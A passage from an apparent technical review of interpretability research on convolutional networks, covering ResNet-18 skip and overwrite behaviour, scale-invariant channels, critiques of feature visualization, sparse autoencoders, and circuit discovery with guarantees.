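For each channel, Longon optimized one image, X_I, to maximize I and another, X_B, to maximize B. Both images target the center neuron, which is the channel's value in the middle of the feature map. Longon left out block 1.0 because its input comes from max pooling, where the gradient is often zero and the optimization gets stuck.

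Feature visualization usually shifts the image by a few random pixels at each step, which makes the result easier to recognize. These shifts also made it harder to strongly activate one particular neuron. Longon therefore turned them off in blocks 1.1 and 2.0 and reduced them in some of the later layers, accepting less recognizable images to get more accurate activations.

The mix ratio compares the channel's final value on the two images:

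M = O(X_I) / O(X_B)

Suppose that X_I shows fur and X_B shows wheels. Three invented channels could then respond like this:

| Channel | Fur image (I + B = O) | Wheel image (I + B = O) | Mix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 |
| Overwrites | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0.125 |
| Mixes | 6 + 0 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 |

The skipping channel still responds mainly to fur after the block. In the overwriting channel, the block cancels most of the fur signal and adds a signal for wheels. The mixing channel responds equally to either fur or wheels, much like a logical OR. Most channels lie between these cases, so Longon describes a skip–overwrite spectrum. Longon caps the ratio at 5 and also assigns 5 where the block's response is negative.

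In block 1.1, for example, channel 25 skips, channel 38 overwrites, and channel 19 mixes. For each channel, Longon shows the nine validation photographs that most strongly activate each of I, B and O, so readers can check whether the photographs for O also appear for I or B.

A low ratio can arise even when the block erases nothing, despite the name "overwrite". If a channel gives 6 + 0 = 6 on fur and 0 + 48 = 48 on wheels, its ratio is again 0.125 because the block's feature is much stronger, although the fur signal passes through the block untouched. A ratio near 1 can also arise without any mixing. If both images show fur, the channel has the same feature before and after the block.

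### Which blocks overwrite

Overwriting dominates in all three downsampling blocks (2.0, 3.0 and 4.0). The ordinary blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 have more varied distributions, with some channels that skip and some that mix. Block 4.1, the last in the network, is also an ordinary block, but all its channels have a ratio below 0.25.

In a downsampling block, the shortcut convolution combines the previous stage's channels into new ones before I is measured. A low ratio there shows that the main path can produce much larger values than the shortcut, not that the block erased any particular one of those earlier channels. This agrees with Ogden's observation that most of the change at downsampling blocks comes from the block's own output. Longon did not investigate why downsampling blocks behave this way.

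In block 4.1, the last block of ResNet-18, every channel ends up with a value more than four times as high on X_B as on X_I. This seems to contradict the evidence that late blocks refine a prediction. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that accuracy rose only gradually over the last blocks of a ResNet-110, and unrolled iterative estimation assumes that all blocks in a stage work on the same features.

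Jastrzębski and colleagues measured how a block changes the loss on ordinary test images, while the mix ratio compares a channel's values on two images optimized to be extreme. For example, block 4.1 might make a modest adjustment to a channel on photographs, adding 0.5 to an input of 2 on a typical photograph of a dog. The channel would still have a mix ratio of about 0.125 if its input could reach 6 on one optimized image and the block's output could reach 48 on the other.

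The old and new features may also be nearly the same. Longon looked at the three channels of block 4.1 with ratios closest to 1 and found that the images for input and block had largely converged. Replacing a feature with a stronger version of itself is close to what Greff and colleagues mean by refinement. But three channels out of 512 are weak evidence, and these three are the least affected by overwriting.

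Chang and colleagues found a link between network depth and the size of block outputs, so a block in ResNet-18 probably changes the stream far more than one in ResNet-110. Recording I and B in block 4.1 on ordinary photographs would show how much of the block's overwriting occurs in normal use.

### How a block skips or overwrites

A channel can skip a block only if the block adds little to it. Longon therefore compared the mix ratio with two measures of weight size: the scale γ in the block's second batch normalization and the average magnitude of the weights in the second convolution. The comparison covers blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, because nearly all channels in the other blocks overwrite. In all three, channels with higher mix ratios had significantly smaller weights. Longon concludes that the network suppresses the block's output in these channels and passes the input on.

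The result for γ is convincing but close to what the mix ratio already measures. Batch normalization gives a channel a standard deviation of about |γ| over the training images. A small γ therefore keeps B small on most images, probably including X_B, which raises the ratio.

The convolution weights are harder to interpret. If every weight in a filter doubles, so do the mean and standard deviation of its output, and batch normalization removes both changes. Small filter weights alone therefore cannot bring a channel's output close to zero. They may be a side effect of a small γ, which weakens the filter's training signal, and weight decay can then shrink the weights further.

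A block could overwrite a channel's old feature by inhibition, subtracting from the channel whenever that feature is present. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this kind of erasing in transformers. Longon looked for it in two ways.

One test was to check the block's output on X_I. Many channels had a negative value, so the block did counteract the input's feature in those channels. In blocks 2.1 and 3.1, the values were significantly lower in channels that overwrite (M < 1) than in channels that skip (M > 1). But many channels that skip had negative values too.

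A negative value is also weak evidence for targeted erasing. If the learned shift β is near zero, the block's average output is near zero too, so its output will be negative on a large share of images, whatever they show. Testing whether the block specifically counteracts fur would require comparing its response to the fur image with its response to images optimized for unrelated channels.

The other test used photographs from the ImageNet validation set. For each channel, Longon took all the images with a positive input and computed the rank correlation between I and B. If a block erases the old feature, B should fall as I rises, and the correlation should be more negative in channels that overwrite. It was more negative in those channels in block 3.1, but not in 1.1 or 2.1.

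Longon considers the evidence for inhibition mixed and suggests that larger weights may cause most of the overwriting. In that case, many of these channels would resemble the one with values of 6 and 48, in which the old feature survives but is comparatively weak. Longon proposes a more direct test, which is to check in the weights whether the features a block subtracts resemble those that activate its input.

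### The same feature at two sizes

The two features that a mixing channel combines may be related. In many of these channels, Longon found what looked like the same pattern at two sizes, smaller in the input and larger in the block's output. The sum of the two would then respond to the pattern at either size.

There was a precedent in InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described families of neurons that detect transformed copies of one feature. Curve detectors, for example, come in ten orientations. When the image turns, the activity moves from one detector to the next. This is equivariance:

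f(g·x) = g·f(x)

On the left, g transforms the image x, and on the right it rearranges the features f in a matching way. Invariance means that the response does not change at all:

f(g·x) = f(x)

A network can build an invariant feature by combining the members of an equivariant family. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into one that responds to both, and curve detectors of different orientations into circle detectors. The same arrangement of weights recurs at several sizes, with small curves forming a small circle in one layer and large curves forming a large circle in a later one. Olah and colleagues caution that such families are not always exact, since a single member may have slightly different connections.

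Small copies usually lie in earlier layers than large ones. To combine them, a network without shortcuts would have to carry the small copy through the layers that compute the large one. In a ResNet, the shortcut does this automatically. The block's two 3 × 3 convolutions enlarge the receptive field, but the shortcut does not. In block 3.1, for example, the receptive field of a neuron grows from 147 pixels wide at the input to 211 at the output. Adding the shortcut to the convolutions' output combines the two sizes in the same channel and at the same position.

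### Searching for scale-invariant channels

To find such channels, Longon used two operations on images. Enlarging cuts out the central 112 × 112 pixels and stretches them to 224 × 224. Shrinking reduces the whole image to 112 × 112 and fills the border by reflecting it. In the 2024 study, a channel had to pass three tests:

1. The final value is similar on both images: 2/3 < M < 3/2.
2. Enlarging the input's image makes the block respond more: B(enlarged X_I) > ReLU(B(X_I)).
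3. Shrinking the block's image makes the input respond more: I(shrunk X_B) > ReLU(I(X_B)).

The ReLU on the right-hand side excludes channels whose response only becomes less negative, such as from −3 to −1, because enlarging the image may have removed something that inhibited the neuron without adding anything that excites it.

Longon then used a scale metric to rank the channels that passed. The metric divides each increase in tests 2 and 3 by the neuron's response to its own optimized image, then adds up the results. The division makes channels with different ranges of activation comparable.

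Some channels passed in blocks 1.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 3.1, but none did in 3.0, 4.0 or 4.1. Longon then dropped the first test to find out whether the overwriting in those last three blocks was the reason. Without that test, an appreciable share of channels passed in 3.0, but only a few did in 4.0 and 4.1. Block 3.0 therefore seems to have related features at two sizes, but its own output outweighs the input. Receptive fields in stage 4 are about as large as the image or larger, which may leave little room for a bigger version of a feature.

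The clearest examples were small and large black dots in block 2.0, rectilinear patterns in 2.1 and slanted cylinders in 3.1. Longon found the examples from block 1.1 less obvious.

As a check, Longon repeated all three tests with photographs, replacing each neuron's optimized image with the nine validation images that activated the neuron most strongly and averaging the responses to them. Only 23 channels passed both versions of the tests.

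A follow-up, *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025), dropped the shrinking test and kept the other two. The table gives the results of both studies and the receptive fields calculated from the filter sizes and strides.

| Block | Receptive field of input, in pixels | Receptive field of block output, in pixels | Passed all 2024 tests with optimized images and photographs | Passed the 2025 tests | Share of channels, 2025 |
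|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 27 | 43 | 1 | 6 | 9.4% |
| 2.0 | 43 | 67 | 4 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 2.1 | 67 | 99 | 9 | 23 | 18% |
| 3.0 | 99 | 147 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3.1 | 147 | 211 | 9 | 46 | 18% |
| 4.0 | 211 | 307 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4.1 | 307 | 435 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the channels that passed in 2025, the nine photographs with the strongest responses for the input never overlapped with the top nine for the block's output. The top nine for the sum often included some from each, plus new ones. This would happen if the sum responds to the pattern at a range of sizes, but it would also happen in a channel that combines two unrelated features. The photographs are therefore stronger evidence of mixing than of scale invariance.

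The tests are easy to pass. They set no minimum for the increase, so a rise from 0 to 0.01 is enough. Enlarging an image also blurs it and crops its edges, and either change might make a neuron respond more. Longon acknowledges that the 2024 criteria are insufficient and probably produce false positives, but neither study estimates how many. One way to estimate this would be to pair each channel's input with the block output of a different, randomly chosen channel and count how often these mismatched pairs pass. If 15% of them did, the 18% in blocks 2.1 and 3.1 would be very weak evidence.

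The results also vary between optimization runs, as Longon notes. The 2025 tests are a subset of the 2024 tests, so every channel that passed in 2024 should have passed again. In block 2.0, channels 3, 7, 15 and 53 passed both the optimized-image and the photograph version in 2024, but the supplement to *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* lists only channels 50 and 53 for that block. At least two of the nine such channels in block 3.1 are also missing. So at least a fifth of the 23 best-supported channels failed an easier version of the test when the optimization ran again.

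### Removing the scale-invariant channels

If these channels help ResNet-18 recognize objects at different sizes, removing them should hurt recognition most when the size changes. Longon tested this in blocks 2.1 and 3.1, which have the most channels that passed.

The experiment used mean ablation. For each selected channel, Longon averaged the center neuron's value over the ImageNet validation images and wrote this average into every position of the channel after the sum, so that the channel carried no information about the image. Longon then measured the ablated network's accuracy on the validation set, first with ordinary images and then with five enlarged versions, made by cutting 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% off the width and height and stretching the remaining center to 224 × 224 pixels. The 50% cut makes objects appear twice as large.

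For comparison, Longon ablated ten random sets of channels per block, each the same size as the scale-invariant set and drawn from channels that had not passed the tests. The scale-invariant channels might be more useful in general, so Longon kept only random sets whose ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary images even more. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so there Longon also accepted sets that left accuracy up to 1% higher than ablating the scale-invariant channels did.

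The result is a ratio, averaged over the ten random sets:

ratio = accuracy without the scale-invariant channels / accuracy without the random channels

Suppose the accuracies are 60% and 59% on ordinary images, a ratio of 1.017, and 44% and 45% on enlarged images, a ratio of 0.978. The lower ratio means that losing the scale-invariant channels does relatively more harm on enlarged images. If these channels had nothing to do with scale, the ratio should stay the same.

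In both blocks, the ratio was lower on enlarged images than on ordinary ones at all five degrees of enlargement. Longon describes the effect as small but consistent across enlargements and random sets, and takes it as tentative evidence that the channels support recognition at different sizes.

The selection of the random sets could produce this effect by itself. Longon chose sets that did unusually large damage on ordinary images, and part of this damage will be specific to those images. On enlarged images, the same sets would tend to do damage closer to the average, a case of regression to the mean. The accuracy in the denominator would then fall less, which would lower the ratio even if the scale-invariant channels had no special role. Repeating the whole procedure with another random set in place of the scale-invariant channels would show how large this bias is.

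The difficulty of finding suitable random sets in block 3.1 means that the 46 scale-invariant channels are more important than most sets of 46 other channels, even on ordinary images. Enlarged images are harder to classify, and losing important channels may hurt accuracy more on any hard image, so noisy or darkened images would have been a useful control. The experiment also only enlarges objects, so it does not test small ones.

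### Optimized images as evidence

All the measurements that place a channel on the spectrum or identify it as scale-invariant come from optimized images, except for the correlations and the repeat with photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that such images show how a network processes photographs.

They first showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show anything. In one demonstration, they modified a layer of a ResNet-50 by adding a component that stays at zero on natural images and becomes active only at very high activations. All 512 channels of the layer then produced nearly the same visualization, while the network's accuracy did not change.

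Optimized images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph. The mix ratio for a ResNet-18 channel is one such activation divided by another, so it describes the channel in a range that photographs may never reach. The balance between input and block could be different at the activation levels photographs produce.

Geirhos and colleagues then examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They optimized an image for each output class and compared its activations with those of photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimized images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, an optimized cat image was no more similar to a cat photograph than a pizza photograph would be. Similarity increased only in the last third.

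This check used visualizations of whole classes, so it does not apply directly to Longon's studies, where most of the scale-invariant channels lie in the middle of the network and respond to simpler patterns such as dots and cylinders. One could still do the same check on these channels by feeding X_I and a channel's top photographs through ResNet-18 and comparing the activations in all the layers before the channel.

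Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what can be learned from the two images that produce a neuron's lowest and highest responses. If those responses are 0 and 10, predicting 5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 5. They show that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. The proof concerns the worst case, so visualizations may still be informative about many real neurons, but one has to check this separately. They recommend feature visualization for exploring a network and advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis.

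By this standard, the mix ratio is a good way to find channels worth studying, but the claim that 18% of a block's channels are scale-invariant needs other evidence. There is some evidence for the 23 channels that also passed with photographs, although the nine photographs with the strongest responses out of 50,000 are still extreme cases. A better test would show the network many photographs of the same object at several sizes and record the channel's response at all three points.

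Geirhos and colleagues had suggested two routes, one of which was to stop maximizing activation. *VITAL* (2025) takes this route and offers a partial remedy. It optimizes an image until its activations in intermediate layers follow the same distribution as those from a set of real images, such as the photographs that activate a neuron most. A mix ratio calculated from the optimized images would describe a more normal range of activations.

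Using several images per neuron would also help. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, every restart of the optimization produced a face-like image, but the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends comparing several restarts. Doing this here would give each channel a range of mix ratios instead of one, which might explain why channels passed the scale tests in one year and failed in the next.

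### Scale in photographs and simple shapes

Studies that do not rely on optimized images give a different impression of how ResNets handle size. In *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs* (2021), Graziani, Lompech and colleagues used photographs of albatrosses, kites and racing cars with a box marking the object. They trained linear regressions to predict the fraction of the image the box covers from a layer's channel averages. In ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, the prediction worked best in the central layers and much worse near the output. The researchers conclude that these networks become invariant to scale only near the end.

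Longon found scale-invariant channels in the middle of ResNet-18, where, according to Graziani and colleagues, object size would be easiest to read. Both can be true, since some channels may be invariant while the stream as a whole still carries information about size. Even in blocks 2.1 and 3.1, about 82% of channels failed the 2025 tests, and a regression can estimate size from these. A channel's average activation across positions could also reveal size even if every neuron were invariant, because a larger object usually activates the channel at more positions and so raises the average.

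Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues tested ResNet-18 more directly in *Beyond neural predictivity*, an undated manuscript. They showed several networks simple shapes with curved outlines at four sizes, from 40% to 100%. For each responsive neuron, they fitted a line to its response as a function of size and took the absolute slope. A neuron that responds equally at all sizes has a slope of 0. The table gives the median for each network's best layer.

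| Network | Shortcuts | Median slope (lower is more invariant) |
|---|---|---|
| HMAX, a model of primate vision that explicitly pools over sizes | Yes | 0.080 |
| ViT-B/16, an image transformer | Yes | 0.156 |
| AlexNet | No | 0.609 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.754 |

No layer of ResNet-18 was nearly as invariant to size as HMAX, and its best layer was less invariant than AlexNet's best layer. These results are medians, so they are compatible with 18% of channels being invariant. But they provide no evidence that shortcuts make a convolutional network as a whole more tolerant of changes in size. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of shortcuts, because AlexNet and ResNet-18 differ in many other ways, such as depth and filter size.

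Longon's two studies include no network without shortcuts, so they don't show whether ResNet-18 needs its residual stream for scale invariance or would have developed it anyway. Training data could explain much of the invariance. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that standard training of such networks includes images at varying scales, which rewards any network for tolerating changes in size. InceptionV1 also builds invariant features without a residual stream, though the examples from Olah and colleagues mostly involve rotation and reflection.

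Longon proposes training two networks, identical except that one has no shortcuts, and comparing how well they recognize objects at different sizes. If the network without shortcuts did as well, researchers could check whether it keeps the small and large copies of a feature in the same layer, so that the next layer can combine them. Longon adds that studying single channels may miss other scale-invariant features, because superposition could hide them, and suggests using group crosscoders to find them.

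In macaques and mice, some neurons in the visual system project past intermediate areas to later ones, like the shortcuts in a ResNet. Longon conjectures that these connections help to build scale invariance. If so, signals about small patterns would take the shorter route, and scale-invariant neurons in later areas should respond slightly faster to small patterns than to large ones. Neither study tests this prediction.

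## 2024–2026: sparse features and circuits in convolutional networks

Longon's measurements treat each channel of ResNet-18 as one unit, but a channel can respond to unrelated things. For example, neuron 359 in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 responds to curves in two very different orientations. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually attribute them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has channels by overlapping them. The ReLU on a ResNet's stream does not rule out superposition.

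In 2020 and 2021, contributors to the "Circuits" research traced by hand how neurons in InceptionV1, which has no residual stream, build on one another, following the weights from layer to layer. Their best-understood example was a family of curve detectors in mixed3b, each responding to curves of one orientation. Gorton (2024) recalls in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* that polysemantic neurons, which nobody could interpret, obstructed this kind of analysis. Gorton applied a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, to the same network.

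### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes activations by directions instead of channels. From an activation vector x, it computes a list of features,

f(x) = ReLU(W·x + c),

and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually has several times more entries than the layer has channels. Training minimizes

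loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes active features. Suppose a layer has two channels and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which gives a penalty of 7λ. It is also 5 times the third direction, which gives a penalty of only 5λ, so training favors the description with one active feature. Some autoencoders, called TopK or k-sparse, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest features.

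### Choices for a ResNet

A convolutional layer produces a grid of vectors, one per image position. The layer applies the same filters at every position, so a direction should mean much the same at each one, and researchers treat each position as a separate training sample. One image gives 3,136 samples in stage 1 of ResNet-18 but only 49 in stage 4. Many positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled ten positions per image from InceptionV1, choosing those with large activations more often.

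In a ResNet, a dictionary can be fitted to F(h), to describe what a single block writes, or to the stream, to describe everything written so far. In a post-activation ResNet, the stream after the ReLU is the more practical choice. Before the ReLU, the autoencoder would use capacity to distinguish −1 from −10, although both become 0. The ReLU would also act on the sum of all the features, so it would be unclear how much each one contributed to the result.

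After the ReLU, no channel is negative, but a sparse autoencoder's directions can contain negative numbers, so one feature can cancel part of another. Non-negative matrix factorization, an older method, prevents this by requiring both the directions and their weights to be non-negative. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders with two methods related to non-negative matrix factorization on four image models. Only one of the four, a ConvNeXt, is a convolutional network, and its residual stream has no ReLU and can be negative.

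Each stage also needs its own dictionary, because a direction with 64 entries cannot describe a state with 128 channels. Within a stage, several blocks could share one dictionary if they use the same coordinates.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, using 5 billion activations per layer. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had channels. Gorton then used artificial images of curves with different orientations and radii to test for curve detectors in mixed3b. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations that no known neuron covered.

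Polysemantic neuron 359 split mainly into three features: one for each of its two curves and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This supports the view that the neuron combines two separate features, although it shows that the result depends on the sparsity penalty.

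Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic comparison. Gorton inspected features more carefully than Longon, who looked at the nine photographs with the strongest activations in ResNet-18. Gorton divided each feature's activation range into ten intervals and sampled images from all of them, which would make it easier to notice if a feature responds to something else at moderate strength.

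InceptionV1's later layers consist of parallel branches with different filter sizes. To save computation, Gorton first fitted the mixed3b autoencoder to the 5 × 5 branch alone, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. But in an autoencoder fitted to all branches together, even the most specialized feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5 × 5 branch, and many features seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, nevertheless reports specialized branches in the later layers mixed4a to mixed4e.

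ResNets have no such branches, but a similar problem could arise between blocks. If two blocks each add part of a feature to the residual stream, a dictionary fitted to either block's output would capture only that block's part, which is another reason to fit the dictionary to the stream.

### Rotated copies of a feature

An ordinary autoencoder represents a curve detector and its rotated copies as unrelated features. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) introduced a method for grouping them. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several activation vectors from one set of features. These vectors can come from different layers, but in a group crosscoder they come from transformed versions of the same image.

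Gorton used 16 rotations of each image and their mirror images, 32 versions in all. The features are computed from the original image alone, but they have to reconstruct mixed3b's activations for all 32 versions, at the position where the same part of the picture ends up. Each feature therefore has 32 directions, one per version. If feature j detects a rotated copy of what feature i detects, shifting j's list of directions by the right number of places should reproduce i's list. Gorton's similarity measure tries every transformation g and keeps the best match:

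S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ))

A map based on this measure grouped the features into clusters that largely matched the families earlier researchers had identified by hand. The 32 directions also show a feature's symmetry. A curve detector's directions repeat only after a full turn, while a line detector's repeat after 180 degrees, because a line looks the same upside down.

Gorton found the clusters clearer than those of an ordinary autoencoder, but the comparison is uneven. The ordinary autoencoder's map used plain cosine similarity, which places rotated copies far apart, while the new measure treats them as the same by design.

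Longon suggested finding scale-invariant features this way, which would require a crosscoder for scaling. Gorton mentions this as a possible extension. Scaling would be less regular than rotation, because sixteen rotations return an image to its starting position, while repeated enlargement never restores the original and loses more of the edges each time. A crosscoder across the blocks of one ResNet stage would be simpler to set up. Each feature would have one direction per block, and comparing these directions would show whether the feature stays in the same channels.

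### One curve feature or many?

The number of curve detectors found in a network may depend on the method used to find them. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that InceptionV1 represents orientation continuously and that both neurons and autoencoder features divide this continuum into segments. Their alternative, a block-sparse featurizer, arranges directions into blocks, which are unrelated to residual blocks. It keeps the k blocks with the largest total activation and lets every coordinate within them take any value, positive or negative. The active blocks indicate what is in the image, and the coordinates within a block indicate which variant it is.

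With 16 directions per group, a single group was active for curves of every orientation. As the researchers rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the group's contribution to the activations traced a closed loop. They split the loop into waves by number of cycles per turn. The waves with one, two and three cycles accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the loop's variance. The two-cycle wave has the same value when the curve is rotated 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues suggest that this explains why some of the neuron families identified in 2020 repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360.

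The single group is good evidence that the curve detectors belong together, but the waves are weaker evidence for a special code, because any closed loop is a sum of such waves and a smooth loop consists mostly of slow ones. Fel and colleagues include a random baseline for this reason. If they are right about the continuum, larger dictionaries will keep producing "missing" curve detectors without revealing anything new in the network. Any count of the features a ResNet block keeps or replaces would then also be arbitrary.

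### Dictionaries for ResNets

Sparse dictionaries for ResNet classifiers appear to be rare. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained one on a ResNet-18 that he had fine-tuned on the ten classes of Imagenette. The dictionary describes the 512 channel averages just before the final classification layer, so it does not show where in the image a feature appears or how the network's blocks built it up.

Each class had one dominant feature. To test whether the network relied on it, Flovik permanently changed the classifier's weights. With d(k) for the feature's value on channel k, and α for the strength of the edit,

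w′(c, k) = w(c, k) · max(0, 1 − α·|d(k)|).

Suppressing a feature weakens the channels that make it up. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes. Some features were more specific. Suppressing one that responded to towers lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are column-shaped, but hardly affected churches, which the network can also recognize by other features. Across ten trainings of the autoencoder, the directions varied but the effect of the edits was consistent.

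One dominant feature per class is unsurprising so close to the classifier in a network trained to separate ten classes. In a version with CIFAR-100's 100 classes, classes shared more features and the edits had larger side effects.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary that does keep the positions, for the last feature maps of the smallest ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. It has 8,192 features for 768 channels, and its reconstructions capture 99.78% of the variance on test images. Classification probably needs far less. In DINOv3, a vision transformer, Fel and colleagues found that classification worsened very little when coarsened activations retained about 80% of the variance.

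High reconstruction accuracy is easy to reach without sparsity. A dictionary of 1,536 features could copy all 768 channels exactly by using one feature for each channel's positive values and one for its negative values. A dictionary is only useful if it reconstructs the activations well with few features active at a time.

### Finding circuits by patching

A dictionary lists features but does not show which parts of the network produce a particular prediction. Circuit discovery looks for a small set of components that can do so by themselves. It relies on patching, a broader form of ablation in which the replacement for a component's activation can also come from a different image. A simple search works as follows:

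1. Start with the whole network and a few example images.
2. Patch one component, beginning with the last layers.
3. If the output stays within a chosen tolerance, leave the component patched. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Continue until every component has had its turn. The unpatched components form the circuit.

The result depends on the images, the tolerance, the order of the components and the replacement values. A circuit that matches the network on three photographs might fail on slightly altered versions of them.

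### Circuits with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replaced the check in step 3 with a mathematical proof. One of their networks is a small post-activation ResNet for CIFAR-10 with two residual blocks. Its components are 72 filters, the same number as in the five convolutions on the main path, so the convolution on the first block's shortcut is apparently always part of the circuit.

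They tested two guarantees. The first, input robustness, required each circuit's logit for the correct class to stay within 2.0 of the full network's, with removed filters set to zero. This had to hold for three photographs of the same class and for every image that differs from one of them by at most 0.015 in each input value, a barely visible change.

To prove this, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verifier program then calculates bounds on the difference between the network's logits and the circuit's over the whole range of images. Such proofs are possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, but they can take exponential time, so the researchers limit each one to 45 seconds.

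In the second guarantee, patching robustness, the photograph stays fixed and the removed filters can take any values that the network would produce on images within 0.03 of that photograph. The tolerance for this guarantee was much stricter, at 0.1.

| Guarantee | How the search checked each removal | Filters kept, out of 72 | Circuits with the guarantee | Time per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
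| Input robustness | On the three photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds |
| Input robustness | By proof | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |
| Patching robustness | With zeros | 65.1 | 46.4% | 0.1 seconds |
| Patching robustness | With averages | 64.1 | 33.3% | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Patching robustness | By proof | 65.6 | 100% | 90 minutes |

For input robustness, circuits proven never to fail on nearby images had, on average, fewer than three more filters than circuits that often failed on them. In one example, a photograph of a bird, the proven circuit had an additional first-layer filter, which was the only one of its first-layer filters to respond positively in the area where most of the image change was. Hadad and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as an explanation of why the circuit is robust.

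Zero patching did better than mean patching in this ResNet, but the standard errors were about 6 percentage points each. Mean patching did better in two of the three other networks tested, so neither method is clearly preferable. The verifier ran out of time on 31% of the checks of zero- and mean-patched circuits, and the percentages exclude those checks.

The patching-robust circuits contain about 90% of the filters, so they do little to simplify the network. The strict tolerance is a likely reason they are so large. The guarantee covers only the logit of the correct class, so the circuit could still give another class a higher logit. A proof that 19 filters reproduce a logit also does not explain what any of them detects.

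A circuit can also contain unnecessary parts even if removing any single part would break it. Suppose a network computes a + b − b, with a separate component for each term. Removing either b term changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the simple search avoids this problem if adding components to a valid circuit always leaves it valid. Requiring both guarantees at once ensures that property under certain conditions. They tested the combination only on a small network for handwritten digits, and proofs of this kind are still far from practical for ResNet-50.

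### Changing the example images

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, applied a different kind of guarantee to ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on ImageNet. They asked whether the circuit found for a class would stay the same if slightly different photographs had been used to find it. Their method runs an existing circuit search many times, each time deleting each photograph with probability p. It includes a neuron if more than a fraction τ of the runs select it and excludes it if more than that fraction reject it. Neurons that meet neither threshold are classed as undecided and are also left out of the circuit.

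With high statistical confidence, the included and excluded neurons then stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of photographs, where r is the largest whole number that satisfies

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for example, the guarantee covers five changes, since 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.9⁶ is 0.53. Each run would use about a tenth of the photographs.

The method scales to large networks because it needs only repeated searches, not a verifier. In the circuit for African crocodiles, it kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. On images unlike those used for the search, accuracy improved by up to 56% with up to 41% fewer neurons. The guarantee covers only the choice of neurons. A search that always selects the same irrelevant neuron would still satisfy the guarantee, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

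### What an additive stream allows

Both ResNet studies select filters or neurons. In vision transformers, researchers have also traced connections, which is easier because the residual stream is a plain sum.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) fits TopK autoencoders to the stream at every layer of three vision transformers. The researchers labeled 6,600 features by hand and found curve detectors there too, in the second layer of one model. They then estimated how strongly each feature u affects the target logit m through a feature d in the next layer:

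importance(u → d) = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u − u′),

where u′ is the median value of u. Working backward from the last layer, they kept the features with the strongest connections to those already selected. In a standard vision transformer, the circuits recovered 94% of the target logit, averaged over circuit sizes. The same method recovered 61% with single neurons, and randomly chosen features recovered 30%. Part of this success came from a correction for noisy gradients, without which the figure for features was 74%.

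Nearly all of this would apply to a ResNet. The derivative ∂d/∂u exists even across a downsampling block, because the two features can come from dictionaries of different sizes. The estimate would be less reliable where a change in u switches a ReLU on or off. The main thing missing is dictionaries for the stream after each block.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, patch single connections instead. They compare a photograph x with a copy x̃ in which software has replaced the object with plausible background. Each attention head or MLP layer v receives the sum of what earlier components wrote, so they can choose for each sender u whether v gets its output on x or on x̃:

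input(v) = Σᵤ [e(u, v) · out(u, x) + (1 − e(u, v)) · out(u, x̃)]

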